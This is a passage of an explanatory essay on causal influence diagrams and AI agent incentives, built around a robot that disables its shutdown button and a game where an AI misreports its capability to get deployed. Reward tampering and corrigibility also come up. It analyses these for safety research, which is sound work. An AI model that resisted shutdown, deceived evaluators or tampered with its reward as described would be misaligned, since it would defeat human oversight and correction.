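# When an AI agent's learned world model differs from its designer's causal graph

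## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives read from them

People who build AI agents want to predict what an agent will have reason to control. A robot that is rewarded for finishing its work may have reason to stop people from switching it off, and a system that learns from a reward signal may have reason to interfere with the signal. One way to analyse such cases is to draw a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings, mark the agent's decision and goal on it, and see which variables lie between them. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford have worked out much of the theory since 2019.

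A weakness of this method is that an agent acts on its world model (whatever in the agent predicts the consequences of its actions), which may not match the designer's diagram. The agent may lack a variable the designer drew, merge two variables, or connect variables differently. How far the designer's conclusions still hold depends on the mismatch and on whether learning removes it.

### Causal graphs and interventions

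A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. An arrow from A to B means that directly changing A, while holding the other variables at some fixed setting, would change B. The variables with arrows into B are B's parents. A causal model adds to the graph a probability distribution for each variable given the values of its parents.

*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses a lawn sprinkler as its example. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3. The grass turns green for certain if the sprinkler is on, and with probability 0.3 if it is off. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.3 to about 0.59 (0.30 out of a total of 0.51). Someone who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.3. Painting is an intervention, written do(grass = green).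 It replaces the distribution that normally governs the grass and leaves the sprinkler's distribution unchanged. The joint probabilities of sprinkler and grass fit an arrow in either direction equally well, so predicting the effect of an intervention also requires knowing which way the arrow points.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened on the same occasion if one thing had been different, so evaluating it requires holding all random factors fixed. Structural causal models do this by putting all randomness into background variables, so that every other variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its own background variable. Given fixed values of the background variables, $X_d$ is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d.

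### Decisions, utilities and a robot with a button

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1980s, and Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) applied them to AI agents in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node: chance variables, which describe the environment; decisions, which the agent makes; and utilities, whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Unlike other arrows, those into a decision show what the agent observes before it chooses. The modeller supplies a distribution for every chance and utility node but not for the decisions. The agent makes those by following a policy, a rule that maps observations to choices, and an optimal policy maximises expected utility. The definition has hardly changed since, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which concerns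 getting AI systems to report what they know, uses much the same one.

Take a robot with a shutdown button. The robot either leaves the button alone or disables it, and disabling costs 1. A human presses the button with probability 0.2. If the button works, a press shuts the robot down, and a robot that has shut down does not finish its task. A finished task is worth 10. The designer's graph, meaning the causal influence diagram that the analyst draws of the agent and its environment, has five nodes:

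- Decision → Shutdown ← Press
- Shutdown → Task → Utility
- Decision → Utility (the cost of disabling)

Press, Shutdown and Task are chance variables. No arrow enters Decision, so the robot sees nothing before it chooses. If it leaves the button alone, it finishes the task with probability 0.8, and its expected utility is 8. If it disables the button, it finishes for certain and gets 10 minus a penalty of 1, which is 9, so an optimal robot disables the button.

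### Instrumental control incentives

The robot disables the button because doing so prevents shutdown. Suppose the same action also darkens a lamp on the robot's casing, and nothing the robot values depends on the lamp. The designer can add an arrow from Decision to Lamp because the influence is real, but it is a side effect and not part of the robot's reason for acting. A useful definition of an incentive has to include Shutdown and exclude Lamp.

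Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, gave one. The agent has a control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there are some observations $pa_D$ that occur with positive probability, and some alternative decision d, such that

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from following its policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility in a nested counterfactual, where X takes the value it would have had under the alternative decision d, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made. If the two sides differ, the decision affects utility through X. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an "instrumental control incentive", a name still in use. In statistical mediation analysis, the difference between the two sides is called a natural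 indirect effect, the part of a treatment's effect that runs through one intermediate variable.

In a plain-language account of the theory, Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer an easier way to picture the left-hand side, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. X carries an incentive if the first copy affects utility.

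The robot's optimal choice is to disable, with an expected utility of 9. If the copy that feeds Shutdown is set to "leave" and the other copy to "disable", disabling still subtracts 1 from the robot's utility, but a press now shuts the robot down as if it had left the button alone. The robot finishes the task with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Since 7 differs from 9, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on Shutdown. The same test on Lamp gives 9 in both cases, because the lamp's state doesn't affect utility. The test on Press also gives 9 in both cases, because in this graph the robot's choice doesn't affect whether the human presses.

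The graph alone is enough to find the candidates, without this arithmetic. Carey and colleagues proved that a graph is compatible with such an incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. (Later papers say that the graph "admits" the incentive.) If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so the two sides of the definition are equal whatever the numbers. If there is such a path, one set of numbers that produces the incentive is enough to prove compatibility. In one such set, each variable along the path copies the one before it and ignores everything else. Utility then equals the decision, so a change in the decision, passed on through X, changes utility.

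In the robot's graph, Shutdown and Task pass the test because both lie on the path Decision → Shutdown → Task → Utility. Press fails because it has a path to Utility but none from Decision. A designer who thought the robot could distract the human would add an arrow from Decision to Press, and Press would then pass too.

The requirement that the agent can reach the variable was added as a correction. The 2019 paper used a broader notion, now usually called value of control, which requires only that the agent would gain from being given control of X. Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even though it cannot bring that about. Press is a similar case. A robot that controlled the human's hand would leave the button alone, prevent a press and collect 10 instead of 9, but it has no such control in the graph.

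*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards over many steps. For an ordinary learner, paths run from each action to utility through all the later states and rewards, so the agent has a control incentive on each of them. The paper's method trains each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which removes the paths through later steps and the control incentives on those steps.

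### What the agent would want to observe, and what it responds to

A variable has value of information when the agent could expect more utility by observing it before choosing than by choosing without it. If a camera shows the robot in advance whether the human will press the button, the robot can take the utility loss from disabling the button only when a press is coming. It gets 10 in the 80 per cent of cases without a press and 9 in the rest, an average of 9.8. Without the camera it could expect 9, so the observation is worth 0.8.

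An observation is redundant ("nonrequisite" in the papers) if it adds nothing useful to the agent's other observations, and an optimal policy can ignore it. Suppose the robot also receives a written log compiled only from the camera footage. The log may contain a good deal of information about the human's hand, but all of it is already in the footage. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends calorie intake from a fitness tracker's step count. An estimate of walking distance computed only from the step count cannot improve the recommendation.

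A criterion called d-separation identifies redundant observations from the graph. Information can travel along a path of arrows in either direction, but observing a common cause or a variable in the middle of a chain blocks it. The causes of a common effect become informative about each other only when someone observes that effect or something downstream of it. A graph admits value of information for a variable when, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, an open path connects the variable to a utility that the decision can influence. The log's only path to utility that does not pass through the decision runs back through the footage, which the robot has already seen, so the log is redundant. If the robot had the log but no camera, the log would be valuable, because redundancy depends on what else the agent observes.

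A response incentive holds for a variable when every optimal policy makes the decision depend on changes in that variable. The graph test is that there is a directed path from the variable to a non-redundant observation, and another from the decision to utility. Before the robot had a camera, Press had value of information, but the robot could not respond to it. With the camera, every optimal policy disables the button if a press is coming and otherwise leaves it alone.

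Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that people want agents to respond to commands in appropriate ways, such as switching off on request, and that graphical analysis can only show whether an agent has an incentive to respond. This robot is highly responsive to the human's intention to switch it off, but it responds by disabling the switch, which is hardly what a designer wants.

### What the graph permits and what the robot does

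The same limit applies to control: a path through Shutdown means only that the robot would have an incentive to control Shutdown under some choice of numbers. Whether this robot has that incentive depends on the actual numbers, and having it doesn't settle whether the robot disables the button. Varying the probability that the button is pressed shows the difference between a possible incentive, an actual incentive and the decision to disable the button.

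| Press probability | Expected utility, leave | Expected utility, disable | Optimal choice | Expected utility if Shutdown followed the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 9 | disable | 7, against 9 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | either | 10 or 8, against 9 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 9 | leave | 10, against 9.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | leave | 10, against 10 |

At a press probability of 0.05, the robot leaves the button alone because its expected utility is 9.5 if it does and 9 if it disables the button. The incentive still exists under the formal definition. In the nested counterfactual, Shutdown behaves as if the robot had disabled the button, but the robot doesn't lose the utility that disabling it would take away. The robot therefore finishes for certain and gets 10 instead of 9.5. A difference in either direction satisfies the definition, so it also covers control that the agent would like to exercise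 but would have to give up too much utility to get.

For any press probability p, the two sides differ by 10p, whichever choice is optimal, so the incentive disappears only at p = 0. The robot's choice depends on whether 10p exceeds the penalty of 1, so it changes at p = 0.1, where the robot is indifferent.

A designer has good reason to know about an incentive the robot never acts on, because the robot could start acting on it without any change to the diagram's arrows. If the penalty for disabling the button fell from 1 to 0.4, a robot facing a press probability of 0.05 would expect 9.6 from disabling it and 9.5 from leaving it alone, so it would disable the button.

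The penalty for disabling the button also explains why some formal arguments about shutdown have a starker conclusion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects without a press will reliably try to prevent one. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself. The robot doesn't meet that condition, because it loses 1 for disabling the button whatever happens next. If the penalty were zero, the flip point would move from 0.1 to 0, and the robot would disable the button at any positive press probability, consistent with the theorem.

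The path test is therefore much better at ruling incentives out than at establishing them. If no path exists, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, and *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) presents the graphical criteria for this purpose. If a path exists, the incentive might be large, negligible or absent, and the graph carries no information about its size. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues conceded in 2019 that their graphical criteria can overestimate incentives. They also expected absence to be rare, by analogy with a known result that almost all probability distributions make variables dependent when the graph allows it. The robot fits that expectation, since its incentive vanishes only when the press probability is exactly zero.

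Inferring behaviour from incentives also assumes that the agent's policy is optimal. The 2019 paper calls perfect rationality almost always unrealistic but defends the assumption as a limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent.

### Whose graph is it?

In this example, the robot's belief about the press probability predicts its choice, even when that belief is wrong. Suppose the human really presses with probability 0.2, but the robot believes the figure is 0.05. The robot will leave the button alone, although disabling it would give an average reward of 9 rather than 8. If the two figures are swapped, the robot will disable the button, although leaving it alone would give a higher average reward.

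Some of the shutdown literature starts from the agent's own beliefs. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a robot's belief about how good its planned action is to compute the robot's incentive to let a human switch it off. In Thorstad's account of Thornley's argument, the uncertainty likewise comes from the agent's beliefs about what its actions might lead to.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues also raise this issue in their list of limitations. They note that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality, and they point to networks of influence diagrams, an older formalism that has nodes for agents' beliefs. They list as a separate limitation that the analyst must know the diagram before applying the method.

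If the robot has only a probability wrong, the designer can, at least on paper, keep the graph and put in the robot's number. A difference in structure is harder to handle. In the discussion under *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, a reader objected that something has to divide the world into variables, and that an AI system may not divide it as people do. The reader imagined a sprinkler whose sensor should turn it on only when a violet cube lies on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to a person but not to the sensor, and comes back a week later to dead grass. The reply was that causal relations are objective once it is settled how to measure and set each variable, and that the owner and the sensor were using different variables.

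That answer seems correct, but it does little to reassure the robot's designer. Shutdown is a variable in the designer's graph because the designer put it there, and the robot's world model may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Predicting what the robot will do requires the agent's graph, a diagram of the variables and causal links in the robot's own beliefs.

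## Diagrams drawn from the agent's own beliefs

The agent's graph, also called a subjective influence diagram, is the causal influence diagram of the variables and causal links in the agent's own beliefs. It uses the same notation as a diagram of the real environment. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of model to represent the agent's beliefs when defining what an agent intends, and the real environment when inferring intentions from behaviour.

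An agent that is certain of its graph chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to that graph. An agent that is unsure which of several diagrams is right has to weight them. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, give a formula for this, which for a single agent reduces to

$$\mathrm{SEU}(\pi) = \sum_G P(G)\, E_G^{\pi}[U].$$

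Here P(G) is the probability the agent gives to diagram G, and the second factor is the average utility policy π would yield if G were correct. The sum is the policy's subjective expected utility. The formula does not include the real environment, so the policy that maximises the sum may yield less utility in practice than another policy.

The incentive tests apply unchanged to the agent's graph. If the agent is unsure which diagram is correct, the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on X only when no diagram with positive probability contains a path from the decision through X to utility.

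### Different probabilities, links and variables

Sometimes the agent's graph has the same variables and arrows as the designer's but different probabilities, as with the robot that misjudged how often a human would press its shutdown button. The path test then gives the same result for both graphs, so the designer has not overlooked a possible incentive.

Two parties with the same data can make opposite choices if they disagree about the causal links. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2021) imagine a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug that reduces plaque, a protein deposit in the brain that accompanies Alzheimer's disease. Her data, which are simulated, cover eighty patients and include a second marker of the disease, called tangles.

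| | Patients | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 30 | 60% |
| Plaque, no tangles | 10 | 70% |
| No plaque, tangles | 10 | 20% |
| Plaque and tangles | 30 | 30% |

Of the patients without plaque, 50 per cent are healthy, compared with 40 per cent of those with plaque. But among patients with the same tangles status, those with plaque are more likely to be healthy. For simplicity, suppose that the drug always removes plaque and that untreated patients resemble the patients in the table as a whole, 45 per cent of whom are healthy.

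If the doctor believes that plaque causes tangles and that both affect health, she uses the overall comparison. She expects 50 per cent of treated patients to be healthy, so she prescribes the drug. If she believes that tangles come first and cause both plaque and ill health, she has to adjust for tangles. Half of the eighty patients have tangles, so she expects 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 per cent of treated patients to be healthy, and she withholds the drug. If she gives each graph a probability of one half, she expects 45 per cent of patients to be healthy with or without the drug, so she is indifferent.

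Both graphs have a path from the drug through plaque to health, so the path test allows an incentive on plaque in either case, although the two beliefs lead to opposite prescriptions. The test's result for tangles differs between the graphs, because the doctor can prescribe the drug for its effect on tangles only if she believes it has one.

When the agent and the designer use different variables, the designer may be unable to state their disagreement in a single graph. Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, study agents who classify the same situations by different attributes. Suppose one car buyer looks only at age and mileage, and another only at type and condition. The first buyer treats two cars of the same age and mileage as interchangeable, even if one is a wreck. Wellman, Hong and Page can draw both buyers in one diagram because they start from a full list of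 a car's possible attributes and make each buyer's classification a function of that list. The designer of a learning system has no such list for the system's world model.

### Intention relative to beliefs

Ward and co-authors use the agent's graph to define intention. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good as the one it chose. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not bother with the fire if he were sure of being paid anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

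Formally, let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative that was open to it. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y, in a set of circumstances W, if

$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi|W}]$$

for some such alternative, and if no smaller Y or W would do. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when, in the circumstances W, the variables in Y take the values that π would have given them. The agent's graph supplies both sides.

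The definition uses sets because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. In one of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of these. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but this doesn't count as intended because Y must be as small as possible. The definition also includes a set of circumstances, which excludes outcomes that happen by luck. For example, a spy who sends false directions to enemy submarines intends them to enter a minefield when the signal arrives, but not when the signal fails and they wander in by themselves.

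Ward and colleagues prove that the path test for intention is the same as the one for instrumental control incentives. The two concepts still differ, because an agent can have an incentive it never acts on, whereas intention concerns the reasons for the policy it actually follows. The robot that leaves its button alone because disabling it isn't worthwhile has an incentive on Shutdown, but it does not leave the button alone in order to influence Shutdown.

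They also prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own graph. Their example is a content recommender that earns utility from watch time. If a user falls asleep with the app open, the recommender gets high utility, but it does not intend for the user to fall asleep because it cannot influence whether that happens. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner would count that outcome as intended simply because it is the best one available.

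A standard case from philosophy shows why the graph has to represent the agent's own beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. An observer's graph has a single variable for the victim, which lies on a path from Louis's driving to something Louis wants. Louis's graph has separate variables for the pedestrian and his uncle, and nothing he wants depends on the pedestrian. So although Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

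### An incentive in both graphs, one or neither

An incentive for a variable may appear in the designer's graph, the agent's graph, both, or neither. The table shows what follows in each case if the designer's graph is correct about the effects of the agent's actions.

| Designer's graph | Agent's graph | Attempts to control the variable | Actual effect on the variable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
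| Incentive | Incentive | Possible | Attempts can succeed | Bob's insurance money |
| Incentive | None | None | Possible side effect | The death of Louis's uncle in the accident |
| None | Incentive | Possible | None, or one that brings no utility | Insurance money, if Bob's policy has lapsed |
| None | None | None | Possible side effect | Alice's car |

Attempts are only "possible" because the agent may have a better use for its decision. The table also doesn't show which direction the agent will push, which differed between the doctor's two graphs.

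If the incentive exists only in the designer's graph, the designer expects attempts at control that the agent has no reason to make. The agent may still be unsafe, because it can affect the variable a great deal without trying to control it. A single observation may not distinguish a side effect from an attempt at control, but blocking the agent's route to the effect can. Bob will look for other matches if his are wet, but Louis will not look for another way to hit that pedestrian if the road is closed. A designer can therefore often remove a side effect by changing the one action that produces it, whereas an agent with an incentive may find another way to produce the effect.

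An incentive that exists only in the agent's graph is more worrying for anyone who uses the path test to rule incentives out, because the absence of a path in the designer's graph does not show that the agent's graph lacks one. If the agent is mistaken, it wastes effort and may do damage, as Bob does if he burns down a garage that is no longer insured. But the mistake may be the designer's. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to change its own reward. Few designers would have drawn an arrow from the controller to the program. An agent that had learned about this link would have an incentive missing from the designer's graph, and its attempts to change its reward could succeed.

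### Networks of influence diagrams

So far, only one party's beliefs have mattered. But a human overseer also acts on a model of the AI system, which may include beliefs about what the system believes. Researchers first built diagrams for such cases to predict opponents. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) considers an American analyst who wants to predict a decision by Iraq. In the paper's method, the analyst draws an influence diagram for Iraq, solves it, and uses the solution as the probability distribution for Iraq's decision in their own model, rather than guessing the probability of each option.

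Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, turn this into a general language. A network contains several multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), called blocks, in which each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular agent. One block represents reality, and each of the others is a mental model that some agent might use. Special chance nodes, whose values are blocks, represent how likely one agent thinks it is that another makes a given decision by solving a given block.

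One example comes from baseball. Alice can tell a runner to steal a base, and Bob, who manages the other team, can call a "pitch-out", which makes a steal riskier but also puts his team at a disadvantage. A slow runner who tries to steal is out with probability 0.8 if Bob calls a pitch-out and 0.6 if he doesn't. For a fast runner, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Bob knows that the runner is slow but thinks, with probability 0.8, that Alice believes him to be fast. The network therefore has two blocks with the same arrows but different values for the runner's speed. In the solution, Bob expects a steal but doesn't call a pitch-out, because a slow runner will probably be out anyway. Alice knows that the runner is slow, so she does not call for a steal.

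Networks of influence diagrams also distinguish an agent's best response from what it actually does. For example, a company may become overconfident about sales after paying for an advertisement, and then set its production using a block that is more optimistic than the one representing reality. This partly relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality in the basic incentive tests.

A related formalism, the interactive influence diagram, models a situation from the perspective of a single agent that infers another's beliefs. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) presents it as an alternative to game-theoretic modelling for cases where an agent's utility depends on other agents' decisions.

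### Incomplete-information diagrams and the evaluation game

Foxabbott and colleagues developed their version with AI evaluations in mind. In their example, an AI agent has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability with probability 0.9. The agent knows its own capability and reports either high or low to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The agent gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 0 for not deploying it.

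The human is testing the agent's honesty and already knows its capability. The agent believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities and that its report is the human's only evidence.

| | The real game | The game in the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| What the human observes | Capability and report | Report only |
| Human's utility from deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
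| An equilibrium policy for the agent | Report truthfully | Always report low capability |
| The human's policy in that equilibrium | Deploy if the report is true | Deploy if the report is "low" |

The agent's graph lacks an arrow from Capability to the human's decision, and it also has the wrong utility for the human.

An incomplete-information MAID is a tuple (N, S\*, **S**), where N is the set of agents, **S** is a set of subjective MAIDs, and S\* is the member of **S** that describes the real situation. Each subjective MAID consists of an ordinary MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over **S**. Because the members of **S** include beliefs, a finite set can represent an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

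In the evaluation game, **S** has two members. The first contains the diagram of the honesty test. In it, the human is certain that they are in the honesty test, while the agent is certain that the second member describes the real situation. The second contains the diagram of the capability test, and in it both parties are certain that they are in a capability test. The agent is therefore wrong about both the test and what the human believes.

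The definition includes a coherence condition,

$$P_i^S(\{S' : P_i^{S'} = P_i^S\}) = 1,$$

which says that agent i gives no probability to any situation in which its own beliefs would be different. An agent can be wrong about everything else, but it knows what it believes. That is a convenient idealisation, and a trained neural network may not satisfy it.

The definition does not require a common prior. Most work on games of incomplete information assumes that all agents began with the same probability distribution and disagree only because they have since observed different things. In the evaluation game, a common prior would have to give the real situation a probability of zero, because the agent gives it zero in both subjective MAIDs, so the human's correct belief could not have come from such a prior. The paper cites a textbook result that beliefs consistent with a common prior make up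 a vanishingly small part (a set of measure zero) of all possible belief structures. It also describes Gal and Pfeffer's networks as depending on a common prior. That seems too strong, since Gal and Pfeffer offer the slow runner as an example without one. A clearer difference is that the newer formalism attaches an agent's beliefs to whole diagrams, whereas the networks attach them to individual decisions.

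Game theory could already represent every situation that the new diagrams can. An extensive-form game is a tree of all possible sequences of moves and chance events, together with a record of which positions a player cannot tell apart. Foxabbott and co-authors give procedures for converting incomplete-information diagrams into extensive-form games of incomplete information and back, and prove that the conversion preserves each agent's subjective expected utility. The equivalence holds for the stage at which the agents already have their beliefs. Without a common prior, the theory has no earlier stage from which to derive those beliefs. The agent's mistake is easier to see in a diagram, where it appears as a missing arrow, than in a tree.

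### Why Nash equilibrium gives way to recursive best response

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Because the new diagrams can be converted to game trees, they have a Nash equilibrium whenever there are finitely many diagrams and actions and the agents remember what they have seen and done. But the concept works badly when the agents believe they are in different games.

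The human is certain that no capability test is taking place, so their behaviour in the test, even if random, doesn't affect their subjective expected utility. One Nash equilibrium therefore has the human deploying at random in the test and the agent always reporting low capability. But the agent thinks that the human believes in the test and would do worse by deploying at random there. The equilibrium doesn't explain why the agent should expect such irrational behaviour.

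Foxabbott and colleagues instead cut off the series of beliefs about beliefs at a finite depth. At the bottom, every agent but one has a fixed policy, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. The analyst solves it, inserts the solution one level up as the policy that agent will follow, and repeats the process until the real situation has a policy for everyone. This is recursive best response. In the evaluation game it takes three steps:

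1. The agent believes that the human expects truthful reports. In the capability test, a human with that expectation would deploy after a report of low capability, for a utility of 1, and refuse after a report of high capability, to avoid −5.
2. The agent's best response is to report low capability every time. It expects the human to deploy it every time.
3. The human foresees this, knows the true capability, and deploys only when the report is true.

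The agent tells the truth when its capability is low, and the human deploys it. When its capability is high, it lies and the human refuses to deploy it. Its average utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, less than the 1 it expected and would have received by reporting honestly.

This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game. In the real game, the agent could do better by being honest. In the game the agent believes in, the human's policy is impossible because it uses information about capability that the human lacks in that game. A designer who solved only the real game would predict honesty, and one who solved only the agent's game would predict that the human always deploys.

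Both graphs contain a path from the agent's report through the human's decision to the agent's utility, so the designer can correctly predict that the agent will choose its report for its effect on the human. But the four-case table would not have been enough to predict whether the agent tries to appear honest or weak, because that depends on how the agent's graph represents the human.

The result also depends on what the agent believes the human expects. Suppose the agent believed that the human expected random reports. A random report carries no information about capability, so a human in the capability test would calculate the expected value of deploying as 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and deploy whatever the report. The agent would then have no reason to prefer either report, and the method would not predict which one the agent makes.

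### Do these diagrams only redescribe behaviour?

A sceptic may object that an analyst can always invent beliefs to fit what an agent did, which would make the explanation worthless. If the doctor withholds the drug, the analyst can say she believed that tangles cause plaque, and if she prescribes it, that she believed plaque causes tangles.

A graph inferred from an agent's choice becomes useful when the analyst keeps it fixed and changes the agent's information, because the agent's next choice can then refute it. Suppose the doctor sees a second set of data, in which patients with and without plaque have the same overall rates of health as before, but tangles are equally common in both groups. If she believes that plaque causes tangles, she should keep prescribing the drug. If she believes that tangles cause plaque, she should switch from withholding the drug to prescribing it, because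 adjusting for tangles now makes no difference.

Ellis and Thysen prove general results of this kind. They show that an agent's choices across many datasets identify the causal chains it relies on and the common causes it adjusts for, and that some patterns of choice fit no graph in their framework. They concede that testing would be impossible without some restriction on how beliefs can be distorted. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, use an agent's preferences between interventions as evidence. They show that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility in some causal model, and they show when that model is unique. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives axioms that are equivalent to the existence of a unique graph. These results do not establish how far such methods can recover the graph of an actual AI system.

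Models of other agents' reasoning have also had some practical success. Gal and Pfeffer built a rock-paper-scissors player that modelled whether its opponent was following a pattern, second-guessing it or third-guessing it. In matches of 3,000 rounds, the player beat all ten leading programs from an earlier competition. Gal and Pfeffer had limited those programs to the last 100 rounds of play and stopped the former winner from switching to random play when it was losing. But the programs' strategies were not known in advance, so the matches did test prediction, though in a very simple setting.

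Changes in behaviour are harder to interpret when the analyst does not know which beliefs have changed. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They tried the test on OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

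The authors offer two other explanations of the refusal. The model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, they say, the original translation may have been intentional after all. The test assumes that the observer and the agent share a graph, but here the observer cannot tell whether they do.

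### Who supplies the possible diagrams?

All of these formalisms start from a set of options that the modeller has specified. Halpern and Piermont fix the variables and their possible values before they look at any preferences. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent repeatedly intervenes on its environment, observes some of the results and updates its beliefs about which causal model is true, but the variables and the possible relations between them are given from the start. Foxabbott and colleagues take the set **S** as given. Recursive best response also requires agents to be "open-minded", meaning that an agent gives some probability to a diagram containing each situation in which it might have to act.

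The modeller also supplies the diagram of the real situation. Foxabbott and colleagues note in a footnote that this "ground-truth" diagram can be read as the modeller's beliefs. In practice, that makes it the designer's graph, including any mistakes the designer has made.

The designer can therefore use the formalism to compute what follows from a difference between two graphs, but it does not help the designer think of the right graph for the agent. If every diagram the designer considers has a Shutdown node, no assignment of probabilities to those diagrams can represent a robot whose world model has no such variable.

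## An agent with no variable for its shutdown button

A robot whose world model contains nothing that corresponds to shutdown still has an expectation about whether it will finish its task, and that expectation determines whether it disables the button. The robots below work in the same environment as before, with a 0.2 probability that the button is pressed, a value of 10 for finishing the task and a penalty of 1 for disabling the button. The true average is 8 if a robot leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it.

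### Three robots that know nothing of shutdown

Each robot's graph contains only Decision, Task and Utility. The robots differ in what they believe about Task.

- The optimistic robot believes that it always finishes. Perhaps nobody pressed the button while it was learning.
- The fatalistic robot has learned that it finishes 80 per cent of the time, and believes that nothing it does can change this. It may have left the button alone throughout its training and put the failures down to chance.
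- The experienced robot has tried both actions many times. It has learned that it finishes 80 per cent of the time if it leaves the button alone and every time if it disables it, but not why.

| Robot | Arrow from Decision to Task | Expected utility, leave | Expected utility, disable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No | 10 | 9 | leave |
| Fatalistic | No | 8 | 7 | leave |
| Experienced | Yes | 8 | 9 | disable |

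None of these graphs contains Shutdown, so none admits an incentive on it. The experienced robot still disables the button because doing so yields 9 rather than 8, the same values as for a robot that understands what the button is for. Its instrumental control incentive is on Task.

A missing variable removes only the incentive on that variable. The behaviour disappears only if the agent's graph also lacks the dependence, which here is the arrow from Decision to Task. A designer who finds no concept of shutdown in a world model therefore cannot rule out the behaviour without also checking for that dependence.

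The experienced robot's graph is the designer's graph averaged over presses and shutdowns, and it gives the right expected utility for both actions. The robot therefore acts like one with a Shutdown variable until something changes. If an engineer disconnects the button from the power supply, a robot with the variable could work out that disabling the button has become pointless, whereas the experienced robot will keep disabling it until its completion rates change. If the human starts to carry a remote control, the robot with the variable may go looking for it, but the experienced robot won't until it happens on some action that improves its completion rate.

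### Breaking the button by accident

The optimistic and fatalistic robots leave the button alone only because disabling it carries a penalty. With no penalty they would be indifferent, and with any small benefit they would disable it. Suppose the button's cable runs across the shortest route to the robot's work, and driving over it saves 0.5 but cuts the cable. The optimistic robot expects 10.5 from driving over the cable and 10 from going around, so it drives over it. The human loses the button, even though the robot cut the cable only as a side effect of taking the shorter route.

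These robots also have no reason to keep the button working. If the cable comes loose and plugging it back in reduces the reward by 0.1, the optimistic robot expects 9.9 if it does so and 10 if it doesn't. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Their conditions include that it tends to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report the fault, and that any new agents it creates are corrigible too. A robot that knows nothing of shutdown would build a helper without a button if doing so gave it slightly more reward.

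### Modified-action Markov decision processes

So far we have assumed the robots' ignorance. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that some common learning algorithms produce something close to it, even in agents that people interrupt all the time.

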